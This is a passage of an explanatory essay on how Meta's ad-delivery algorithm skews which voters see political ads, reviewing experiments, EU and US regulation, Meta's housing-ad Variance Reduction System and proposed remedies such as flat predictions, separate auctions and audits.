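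The real mix of ads in 2020 was more one-sided than in this example. Among ads from groups with financial ties to the presidential campaigns, 93% of the partisan ads that Democrats saw were pro-Democratic and 83% of those that Republicans saw were pro-Republican. But the advertisers targeted 90% of these ads using uploaded lists, records of visits to their websites or lookalike audiences, so they probably chose much of this division themselves. They often wanted donations from supporters. Under a broader definition of a presidential ad, 46% of showings were for fundraising and only 26% were for persuasion. Independents saw the fewest political ads, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. Allcott and colleagues don't separate the campaigns' influence on who saw the ads from Meta's.

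### Removing political ads before the 2020 election

The same study tested whether the ads had any effect. Meta paid for the study and employed ten of the researchers, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. From September 24 to November 3, 2020, a randomly chosen group on each network saw no political ads. Another group on Facebook stopped seeing only the political ads targeted using lists, website visits or lookalike audiences, which cut its political ads from 23 a week to 10. Control groups saw the usual ads. Meta replaced each removed ad with the next one in line, so the total number of ads stayed the same. The researchers surveyed participants before and after, and checked turnout and donations against public records.

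The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the effect of removing all political ads from Facebook. Figures without a unit are in standard deviations, except those for the vote.

| Outcome | What it measures | Effect of removing the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Candidates' policies, recent news, telling true claims from false | −0.050 to 0.031 |
| Affective polarisation | Liking one's own party more than the other | −0.037 to 0.032 |
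| Issue polarisation | Agreeing with one's party on eight issues | −0.011 to 0.036 |
| Perceived legitimacy | Believing that elections are free and fair | −0.052 to 0.025 |
| Participation | Protests, donations, petitions, political talk | −0.033 to 0.031 |
| Engagement | Reactions to political posts and similar activity on Facebook | 0.005 to 0.036 |
| Trump's favourability | Approval, and warmth compared with Biden | −0.014 to 0.017 |
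| Turnout | People who said they voted | −2.7 to 0.2 percentage points |
| Vote | 1 for Trump, −1 for Biden, 0 for neither | −0.015 to 0.026 |

Only the interval for engagement excludes zero, and that result isn't significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. People who stopped seeing only the list-targeted ads shifted slightly towards Trump, but that result wasn't significant after the same correction either, and no such shift appeared among people who stopped seeing all political ads.

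These intervals rule out large effects but not smaller ones. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other people. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so six weeks of ads could still have added nearly two years' worth of growth.

The effect of removing ads on turnout is much less certain than the article suggests. The article reports that its intervals rule out effects above 0.0069 percentage points. This must be a slip for 0.69, since the researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 1.5 points. Even 0.69 is a limit only on how much removing ads could have raised turnout. Based on the survey answers, removing them could also have lowered turnout by up to 2.7 points, which would mean that the ads had brought people to the polls. Voting records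 limit this possible decrease to 1.3 points.

The average effect on Trump's vote could also hide persuasion, because the effects of Biden's and Trump's ads may cancel out. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimated how much the ads helped each viewer's own party. They found a gain of 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, counting a voter who switches from one candidate to the other as two. This isn't statistically significant, so the study leaves open whether the ads won a few votes, but a gain of 2 votes per 100 on only one side could decide a close state.

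The ads don't seem to have taught people much. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), a companion experiment, reports that people who gave up Facebook altogether knew less about general news, although their overall knowledge score didn't change significantly. If Facebook informed its users, they probably learned more from ordinary posts than from ads.

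Results could differ among other users or in other elections. Only about 1.3% of the Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part, and ads may matter least in the final weeks of a bitter presidential race. Allcott and colleagues compare their estimate of less than one vote per thousand showings with a study of Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, where ads about incumbents' performance won about 23 votes per thousand showings. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 14, so it may be far too high, but larger effects are plausible where voters know little about the candidates.

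### Why removing ads doesn't test skew

The experiment compared the usual ads with no ads. To measure the effect of skew, an experiment would need to compare the usual ads with the same number of ads delivered evenly, and the result could be quite different.

Suppose a Republican sees six Trump ads and two Biden ads under Meta's delivery, but would see four of each under even delivery. The table shows the net push towards Trump in two cases, in arbitrary units. Each Trump ad pushes this voter one unit towards Trump in both cases. Each Biden ad pushes the voter back one unit in the first case and three in the second.

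| | Trump ads | Biden ads | Net push if Biden ads count for one | Net push if Biden ads count for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's delivery | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Even delivery | 4 | 4 | 0 | −8 |

If Trump and Biden ads are equally strong, removing all the ads and evening out the mix both change the push by 4 units, so an experiment that found no effect from removal would also be evidence against an effect from skew. If Biden ads are three times as strong, removing all the ads has no effect, even though the skew keeps the voter 8 units closer to Trump than an even mix would.

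Ads from the opposing party may well affect people more than ads from their own. The ads people saw from their own party were mostly requests for donations, while persuasion was the most common goal of those from the other party. A committed Trump supporter also can't become much more supportive of Trump.

Still, these results are compatible with a large effect of skew only if the two parties' ads happened to cancel each other out. That seems unlikely among both parties' voters, because Republicans saw a far larger share of opposing ads than Democrats did. By the broader definition, 34% of the partisan presidential ads that Republicans saw were pro-Democratic, while only 8% of those that Democrats saw were pro-Republican. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on either party's voters.

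Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that television ads win about six votes per $1,000. If online ads did as well, a campaign that spent $1 million on ads to its opponent's voters would gain roughly 6,000 votes with even delivery. If skew cut the ads' reach by a fifth, about the shortfall against a neutral ad in the 2019 audit, the campaign would gain about 1,200 fewer votes. Its rival would face a similar loss when advertising to the campaign's supporters, so much of the effect would cancel out unless one side relied more than the other on winning over opposing voters.

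We can learn little from this about climate ads. Meta's political category includes ads on social issues, so the experiment probably removed climate ads too, but the researchers didn't include climate among the eight issues on which they measured polarisation.

### What users gain from personalised ads

Delivering ads evenly would also have drawbacks. For a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. For one group, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. For a comparison group, it processed the ads but left them unchanged.

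People clicked on the mismatched ads 0.25 standard deviations less. Their time on Facebook didn't change significantly in the first six weeks, but over nineteen weeks it fell by 1.7 minutes a day, or 13%. The number of posts and comments they viewed also fell by 13%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people slowly revised their opinion of Facebook as they saw less relevant ads. This is good evidence that personalised ads make the feed more engaging, and it somewhat supports Facebook's argument that relevant ads benefit users as well as advertisers.

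How much users value the difference is less clear. Seeing mismatched ads did not significantly change how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, but this estimate was imprecise. The experiment also covered ads of every kind and undid both the advertisers' targeting and Meta's delivery, so it doesn't show what users would lose if the only change were that Meta delivered political ads more evenly.

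Skewed delivery of political ads most clearly benefits users when a campaign wants donations, because people who are unlikely to give don't see a request they would ignore. Clicks are a poor measure of how useful a persuasive ad is to the other side's voters, since someone can learn a candidate's position from an ad they dislike and never click on.

Ali and colleagues object that a campaign can't reach unpersuaded voters at the price its rival pays. They argue that a campaign that buys ads across a region might reasonably expect an audience whose politics are typical of that region. They also worry that voters whose politics Facebook guesses wrongly may see a narrow set of ads that doesn't match their views. Because the page an ad links to can affect delivery by itself, two local candidates who agree on an issue could run the same ad about it and reach different people at different prices.

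### Whether hearing the other side changes minds

Sending people more of the other side's ads might not make them more open-minded. In a late 2017 experiment, Bail, Argyle and colleagues offered some regular Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, though the users didn't know this in advance.

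Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate rose to 0.60 points for those who followed the account and correctly answered every question about its posts, but only 53 Republicans met both conditions. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

Seeing an ad once between two posts is much weaker exposure than being paid to read messages for a month. Those messages also came from prominent partisans, and may irritate people more than a moderate appeal would. Bail and colleagues couldn't rule out that seeing more politics of any kind had caused the change, and they warned against assuming that opposing views increase polarisation in every setting.

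Several other experiments suggest the opposite. In late 2020, David Broockman and Josh Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) reports that the viewers learned from it and their attitudes became more moderate. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) found that randomly offering people Facebook subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited.

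The most recent study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested several ways of reordering or adding to social media feeds. One version added posts from a politically balanced set of news sources, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. This reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. Delivering political ads more evenly would probably reduce polarisation less, because an opponent's campaign ad is harsher than balanced news and political ads make up a much smaller part of most feeds.

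*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how opinions spread, calls the experimental evidence mixed. In its model, contact with the other side reduces division when people tend to move towards the views they encounter, and increases it when they tend to move away from them. If that is right, delivering ads evenly to both sides could reduce division with some messages and increase it with others.

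Algorithms can affect political attitudes through ordinary posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed how often 1,256 X users saw hostile partisan posts during the 2024 presidential campaign. After ten days, the users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Another experiment switched X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and their opinions moved to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. The debate about ads lacks comparisons of this kind.

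### The harms that don't depend on persuasion

Even if ads change few votes, unequal prices can put one candidate at a disadvantage. Suppose a district has 60,000 Republicans and 40,000 Democrats, and showing an ad to 1,000 people costs a candidate $10 if they support the candidate's own party and $20 if they support the other. The Republican candidate can reach everyone for $1,400, while the Democrat pays $1,600, or 14% more. The extra cost is higher for the party with fewer supporters, which has the greater need to win people over.

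Ads can be valuable to a campaign without moving public opinion, so it still matters if one candidate pays more for them than another. Allcott and colleagues can't rule out that $1,000 of presidential advertising brought in up to $2,208 in donations, which would have more than paid for the ads. They conclude that very small effects could have made the ads worthwhile because ads are so cheap. A candidate who pays more to reach the same people has less money left for everything else.

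Voters also have an interest in hearing from candidates, even when the ads don't change their minds. Someone who never sees a party's promises can't challenge them or hold the party to them after the election. European records show that men and women saw different mixes of parties' ads, and in America undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided ones. Campaigns may have intended some of these differences, but where Meta's predictions cause them, neither the candidate nor the voter has chosen them.

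Ali and colleagues argue that Facebook holds significant power over political debate without public scrutiny, and that its choices are likely to follow its business interests. A small average effect doesn't remove this concern, because a delivery fault could still affect one campaign in the last weeks of a close race, as Lula's campaign suspected had happened in Brazil.

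## Rules and technical changes meant to limit skewed delivery

Many proposed remedies for political ads limit how advertisers can target audiences. Critics say this can worsen skewed delivery, because when an advertiser can choose only a region, the platform decides who in that region sees the ad.

### Limits on targeting

If a Democratic campaign can upload a list of the Republicans it wants to reach, nearly everyone who sees the ad will be a Republican, however strongly the algorithm skews delivery toward Democrats. When the campaign can target only by state, the ad may reach three Democrats for every Republican, as in the earlier clean-energy example.

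American advertisers can't target housing ads by gender or postcode, but Corpus and Koenecke point out that such restrictions don't remove the causes of skewed delivery. Meta also changed its lookalike tool for housing ads under a 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, described in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the tool's audiences were still biased.

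So limits on targeting don't remove skew, but it is less certain that they increase it. Ali and colleagues found less skew in larger audiences, which seems to be evidence against an increase. However, each of those audiences contained only one political side and had its own budget, so the result doesn't show what happens when a campaign has to combine both sides in one audience.

Limits on detailed targeting might also change less than either side expects. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), based on more than 113 elections, reports that in the median election, 7.06% of the budget went to ads with three or more targeting criteria. Advertisers most often used a single criterion, usually location, so Meta was already choosing from a broad audience for most political ads. A ban on uploaded lists would matter more, because those lists give a campaign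 its simplest way to correct skew, by letting it set aside money for its opponents' voters.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws bear on ad delivery. One, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has its strictest rules for platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, and the European Commission enforces these rules itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These platforms must keep a searchable archive of ads, and the law provides for vetted researchers to get access to data. The platforms must also publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose, along with outside audits. These risks include the spread of illegal content and threats to free expression (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). An auditor could reasonably add skewed delivery of political ads to that list, but would need data from the platform to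 measure the skew.

The second law deals with delivery directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines "ad-delivery techniques" separately from targeting, and its preamble recognises that delivery algorithms are opaque and can have effects the advertiser didn't intend. A platform may use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only under three conditions:

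1. The company using the data collected it from the person concerned.
2. That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The technique doesn't profile people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions.

Anyone who refuses must be able to use the service without political ads. The regulation also has several disclosure rules.

| Rule | What it provides | What it leaves out |
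|---|---|---|
| A notice with each ad | Who paid and how much, the number of views, the groups targeted, the main settings for targeting and delivery, and any use of AI | The make-up of the audience that saw the ad |
| A yearly risk assessment | The effects of these techniques on fundamental rights | An outside check, since the company writes it |
| Answers to requests | The same information for researchers, journalists, parties, campaign groups and election observers | Exact sums, which the company may give as ranges |
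| A European archive | Every online political ad and its notice, for seven years | Whatever the notices omit |

Meta's Ad Library gave the age and gender of the people who saw each political ad. The new notices don't have to, and this is the gap that matters most for measuring skew. Researchers would learn much more from the notices about how a party chose its audience, but could learn less about who saw the ads.

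The consent rules' effect on skew is hard to predict. Meta clearly couldn't sort users by a label such as "likely conservative". But a model trained on clicks can learn much the same thing from the pages people read, and it isn't clear whether this would count as profiling by political opinion. The rules could also create a new skew if Greens refused consent more often than other voters, because Greens would then see fewer ads from every party.

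### Enforcement up to late 2026

The regulation came fully into force on October 10, 2025. National authorities can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover for breaking the disclosure rules, and data protection authorities enforce the rules on consent and profiling.

Progress on the law has been slow. According to the European Commission's page *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version of the archive opened on October 12, 2026, a year after the rules took effect, and isn't yet fully operational. In January 2026, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed that the country had no authority or penalties in place, according to the campaign group Liberties. Ireland's electoral commission was still examining problems with the rules in October, according to an Irish Independent report quoted by WorldbyStorm (2026) in *Transparency rules around political advertising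 in Ireland*.

The Commission has been more active under the DSA, though none of the cases below was about which voters see a political ad. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's ad archive fell short of the law, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. The US government says it will support Elon Musk's challenge to that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta didn't protect users from scam ads, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3. If it confirms that finding, Meta could also be fined up to 6% of turnover.

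### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU

Google stopped selling political ads in the EU on September 22, 2025, and Meta followed on October 6, days before the regulation took full effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected specifically to the "extensive restrictions on ad targeting and delivery". It argued that complying would mean selling a product that didn't work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it.

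The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified, because the profiling rule is so unclear. But Meta could have offered political ads that used no personal data, such as ads shown to random users in a chosen city. These would presumably have earned less per showing. Meta evidently preferred to leave the market, so nobody knows whether the consent rules would have reduced skew.

The withdrawal also reduced the available evidence, because Google deleted seven years of European political ads from its archive, according to AlgoSoc. The disclosures required by the law have been a poor substitute so far. For the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc tracked 65 campaigns on a website where advertisers reported their own spending, and only 43 listed the media they had used. Those that didn't included a €2.4 million campaign by D66, the election's biggest spender.

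Meta's ban restricts climate groups more than the regulation requires. The regulation covers messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, so it would cover an ad for a bill to close coal plants but might not cover one that simply explained global warming. Meta's ban also covers "social issue" ads. *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe*, by the political ad tracking group Who Targets Me, describes Meta's ban as broader than Google's. It says charities lost out because they had spent millions of euros a year on ads to press for political change and find supporters. An energy company may still be able to advertise its wind farms as ordinary commerce, which would leave its side of the climate debate with more paid reach than its critics.

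Campaigns have turned to unpaid posts. *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Estonian parties are relying on them more as they prepare for parliamentary elections. One party's secretary-general said posts have to be engaging to spread. The algorithm that ranks unpaid posts replaces the one that ranks ads, and a party can't pay to get around it. Who Targets Me gives the example of a Paris politician's posts appearing in the feeds of voters in Perpignan, who can't vote for that politician.

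Some political ads also get past the ban. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* reported that Irish politicians' ads were still running, and that Meta rejects such ads when it becomes aware of them. EDMO's *The Houdini ads*, from a European network that studies disinformation, describes ads getting past both companies' filters in Hungary. These failures are unsurprising, since Le Pochat and colleagues found that Facebook got most of its judgements about undeclared political ads wrong. An advertiser that evades the ban gets Meta's normal delivery without having to meet the consent and disclosure rules. Liberties wants the Commission to make clear that a platform can't escape the regulation by formally banning political ads.

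### American rules

American broadcasting law offers a model for equal access. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to rivals for the same office. In the weeks before an election, it also can't charge candidates more than its most favoured commercial advertisers pay for the same kind of slot.

The First Amendment makes it difficult to extend such duties to Facebook. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a fairness rule for broadcasters, largely because frequencies were scarce. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. That question might also be open for Meta's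 ad auction, because the auction depends heavily on predicted clicks and sells a service to the speaker. But a court could equally decide that choosing which ads to show is an editorial decision.

An equal opportunities rule might not help much. Meta could reply that it already lets every candidate enter the same auction, and the Sanders and Trump ads got different prices under those rules. Requiring Meta to charge a Democrat and a Republican the same price to reach the same thousand people would do more. Meta would then have to ignore its predictions when setting the price, or cover the difference itself.

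The United States instead has a voluntary freeze. Meta accepted no new political or social-issue ads from October 27 to November 3, 2026, the last week of the midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know*, explains that there would not be enough time to contest new claims. Ads that had already appeared at least once could keep running. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*, their advertisers could change bids, budgets and end dates, but not the creative, placement, targeting or optimisation.

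The freeze leaves the delivery algorithm running but removes some ways to correct skewed delivery. If a campaign found on October 28 that its ad wasn't reaching Republicans, it couldn't create a new ad for them. It could still shift money towards them if it had already launched a separate ad for each party, so campaigns worried about skew have a good reason to divide their ads before a freeze begins.

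### How Meta evens out housing ads

Meta does correct skewed delivery in one area. In 2022 it settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS). *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes how it works:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is about housing.
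2. Meta takes a sample of the targeted users and adds up every ad impression they received in the past 30 days. If women received 55% of those impressions, the "eligible ratio" for women is 55%. This allows for some people using the apps more than others.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta regularly calculates the share of its impressions that has gone to each group. Gender comes from users' profiles, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.
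4. It calculates the variance, or the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible ratios.
5. Before each auction, a model takes the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, and decides whether to raise or lower the bid.

The formula for the fourth step is:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance by gender under 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by race under 10% for 81%. Variance here is essentially delivery skew, measured in impressions, and is unrelated to the statistical term. If men account for 75% of an ad's impressions but 50% of its eligible audience, the variance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25), or 25%.

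Meta doesn't use the system to balance the politics of an audience, but the clean-energy example shows what would happen if it did. There, the ad was worth 5 cents for left-leaning users and 3 cents for right-leaning ones. The table is based on the assumption that the group still pays the value it displaces.

| Correction | Left-leaning people reached | Right-leaning people reached | Cost | Expected clicks |
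|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 500 | $65 | 18 |
| Raise bids for right-leaning users | 1,500 | 1,500 | $105 | 24 |
| Lower bids for left-leaning users | 500 | 500 | $25 | 8 |
| Some of both (4 cents for everyone) | 1,000 | 1,000 | $60 | 16 |

All three corrections reduce the variance from 25% to zero, so they count as equally good under the settlement. But lowering bids doesn't show the ad to any more right-leaning people. The evaluation calls this "leveling down" and criticises the settlement for allowing it.

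### What the evaluation found

The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, half to test race and half to test gender. In each pair, they ran one copy normally and declared the other as a housing ad so that VRS would apply. They used ads for other things, such as golf, hair products and universities, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules. They gave each copy a budget of $20 for 24 hours and targeted it at a list of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender.

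Without VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs of ads. With VRS, it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender was lower to begin with, at under 5% for 15 of the 18 ads run without VRS.

Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that VRS had corrected. This weakens the test, because it almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target. If VRS had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, the test wouldn't have detected it. Still, VRS clearly has a substantial effect, because it brought the audiences of a hair-product ad and a golf ad close together, and those ads normally reach very different people.

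On average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people than ads without it and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less with VRS. The copies with and without VRS ran on separate random lists, so differences in competition add some noise to these figures.

VRS also seems much weaker for job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover but to which Meta voluntarily extended it. The hair-product ad's audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing, 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% without any correction. A voluntary version for political ads might be similarly weak.

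Two loopholes in the settlement would matter for politics too. The settlement counts impressions, so Meta could satisfy it by showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. In the researchers' illustration, which used about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. A company allowed to miss its target for 19% of ads could therefore leave most impressions uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small ads.

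### Whether the correction could work for politics

VRS requires data on which group each user belongs to. To use it for political ads, Meta would have to record or infer the party preferences of everyone who might see an ad. Using such labels to deliver political ads would probably be illegal under the EU's regulation. In the United States, Meta could match users to voter files, but many states don't register voters by party. A database of people's politics would also be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

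Wrong labels would cause more problems here than in an audit. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 users labelled right-leaning in the clean-energy example actually lean left, and Meta's click predictions reflect their real tastes. To reach more of the labelled group, VRS raises the bids by a third. The ad is now worth 4 cents for users who really lean right and 6.7 cents for the mislabelled ones, and it reaches 850 right-leaning users and 350 mislabelled ones. VRS would therefore meet its target partly by reaching mislabelled users, who make up 15% of the labelled group but 29% of those reached.

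People also agree less about what the target should be for political and climate ads than for housing ads. Most people accept that women and men should have an equal chance to see an ad for a flat to rent. But a campaign asking its supporters for donations would waste money if its ads were delivered evenly. A better approach would let advertisers request even delivery when they want to persuade people, and leave it off otherwise.

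Advertisers can already do something similar by splitting their budgets. The evaluation compared a $20 ad corrected by VRS with four $5 ads for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of comparisons, the four separate ads together reached more people from each group for the same total. The researchers warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and this is particularly true in politics. At $10 per thousand Democrats and $15 per thousand Republicans, $500 for each side reaches 50,000 Democrats and 33,333 Republicans. To reach equal numbers, the campaign should divide the money in proportion to the prices:

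Republican share of the budget = 15 ÷ (10 + 15) = 60%

The campaign then reaches 40,000 people on each side. The total falls from 83,333 to 80,000, which seems a small loss for a campaign that wants to persuade both sides. In practice, prices rise as an ad reaches more people, so the campaign would have to adjust the split while the ads run.

Splitting a budget by party leaves out everyone whose party is unknown. Corpus and Koenecke dealt with the same problem, with gender instead of party, for the state government that was advertising its small-business website on Google. The state wanted half of its audience to be women, but the ads kept going disproportionately to users labelled male. Google lets advertisers target men or women, but not users of unknown gender. In January and February 2025, Corpus and Koenecke ran a split that combined gender targeting with delivery to users of unknown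 gender. They report that it reduced the skew without excluding those users, and cost less than a more finely targeted split.

The people whose gender is unknown presumably include both women and men, so the true gender balance remains uncertain. But the basic idea is useful for a campaign, which could buy one ad for registered Democrats, one for registered Republicans and a third for the whole area that excludes both lists. The third would reach independents and people who aren't registered.

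Corpus and Koenecke prefer this approach to VRS partly because it lets the advertiser choose the target. For example, a public agency may want to reach more Spanish speakers, and VRS can't help with that.

### Delivery without predictions

Meta could even out the delivery of political ads without labelling anybody by giving each ad a single estimated action rate for all users, instead of predicting each person's response. In the clean-energy example, the average rate is 0.8%, so the ad is worth 4 cents for everyone. The last row of the table shows the result, which is an even audience, a lower cost per person and two fewer clicks.

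Some skew would probably remain. Meta would also have to stop using individual predictions in the quality score and in Andromeda, the stage that drops most ads before the auction. Even then, shops would bid more for some users than for others. Meta could avoid this only by picking users at random from the targeted audience and charging whatever each showing costs. Campaigns would then pay more for the users shops want, and those seeking donations would lose the most.

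Random delivery would be more useful for measuring skew. Meta could spend 5% of each political campaign's budget on showing its ads to randomly chosen users, then report the makeup of both the random audience and the audience its algorithm chose. The difference between the two would be the algorithm's effect for that ad content, which outsiders can't measure today. If randomly shown ads earned a fifth fewer clicks per dollar, a campaign would lose about 1% of its clicks. Meta would need party labels to report the political difference, but an advertiser could estimate it without them by targeting lists of people in which region indicates party.

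The researchers who evaluated VRS suggest letting users turn off relevance optimisation for housing, job and credit ads. A similar switch for political ads would cost Meta little if few people used it. It would also reveal little about skewed delivery, because people who look for such a setting are unlikely to be typical voters.

### A separate auction for political ads

Another option is to reserve some places in the feed for political ads, so that campaigns compete only with one another. This would protect them from changes in what shops bid. If men see more political ads only because shops bid more for women, a separate auction should correct the imbalance.

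On its own, however, a separate auction could make political skew much worse. Suppose only the clean-energy group and its opponent compete, and the opponent's ad is worth 3 cents for left-leaning users and 5 cents for right-leaning ones. The clean-energy ad wins every left-leaning user and loses every right-leaning one, so its audience goes from 75% left-leaning to 100%. In the open auction, it competed against a mixture of other ads and sometimes won even right-leaning users. A separate auction would therefore also need flat predictions or a rule that rotates the ads.

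Meta would lose money whenever a shop would have paid more for a place reserved for political ads. Somebody would also have to decide how many places to reserve, and therefore how many political ads people see. But Meta could publish a going price for political ads in each state, and a campaign could finally check whether it was paying more than its rivals. The scheme would also depend on Meta recognising political ads, and Meta still misses some in countries where it has banned them.

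### Audits with the platform's help

An audit wouldn't correct the skew, but it would be the easiest of these changes to try. The review set up by the housing settlement is a poor model. Meta pays the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Guidehouse checks the arithmetic on totals that Meta has prepared and compares the results with the targets. It can't inspect Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and gets no information about costs, so it couldn't have found the 12% increase.

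The evaluation proposes letting auditors see the numbers that decide the auction, with safeguards for privacy. For political ads, an auditor could upload separate lists of registered Democrats and Republicans and submit several ads from each side. Meta would return each ad's average estimated action rate for each list, adding a little random noise so that nobody could work out an individual's score. If a Sanders ad scored 1% among Democrats and 0.6% among Republicans before anyone had seen it, the auditor would know that Meta's predictions were a source of skew. The auditor could also ask how many people on each list Andromeda had dropped the ad for, which would show whether the skew began earlier.

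Meta could go further by rerunning a sample of past auctions with flat predictions and reporting how each ad's audience would have changed. This would estimate the algorithm's effect without showing anyone an extra ad, but it couldn't capture how advertisers would change their bids in response. The main drawbacks would be the engineers' time it takes and some risk to privacy and trade secrets. Auditors would also need to confirm that the figures came from the real system, for instance by buying a few of the same ads and comparing the audiences.
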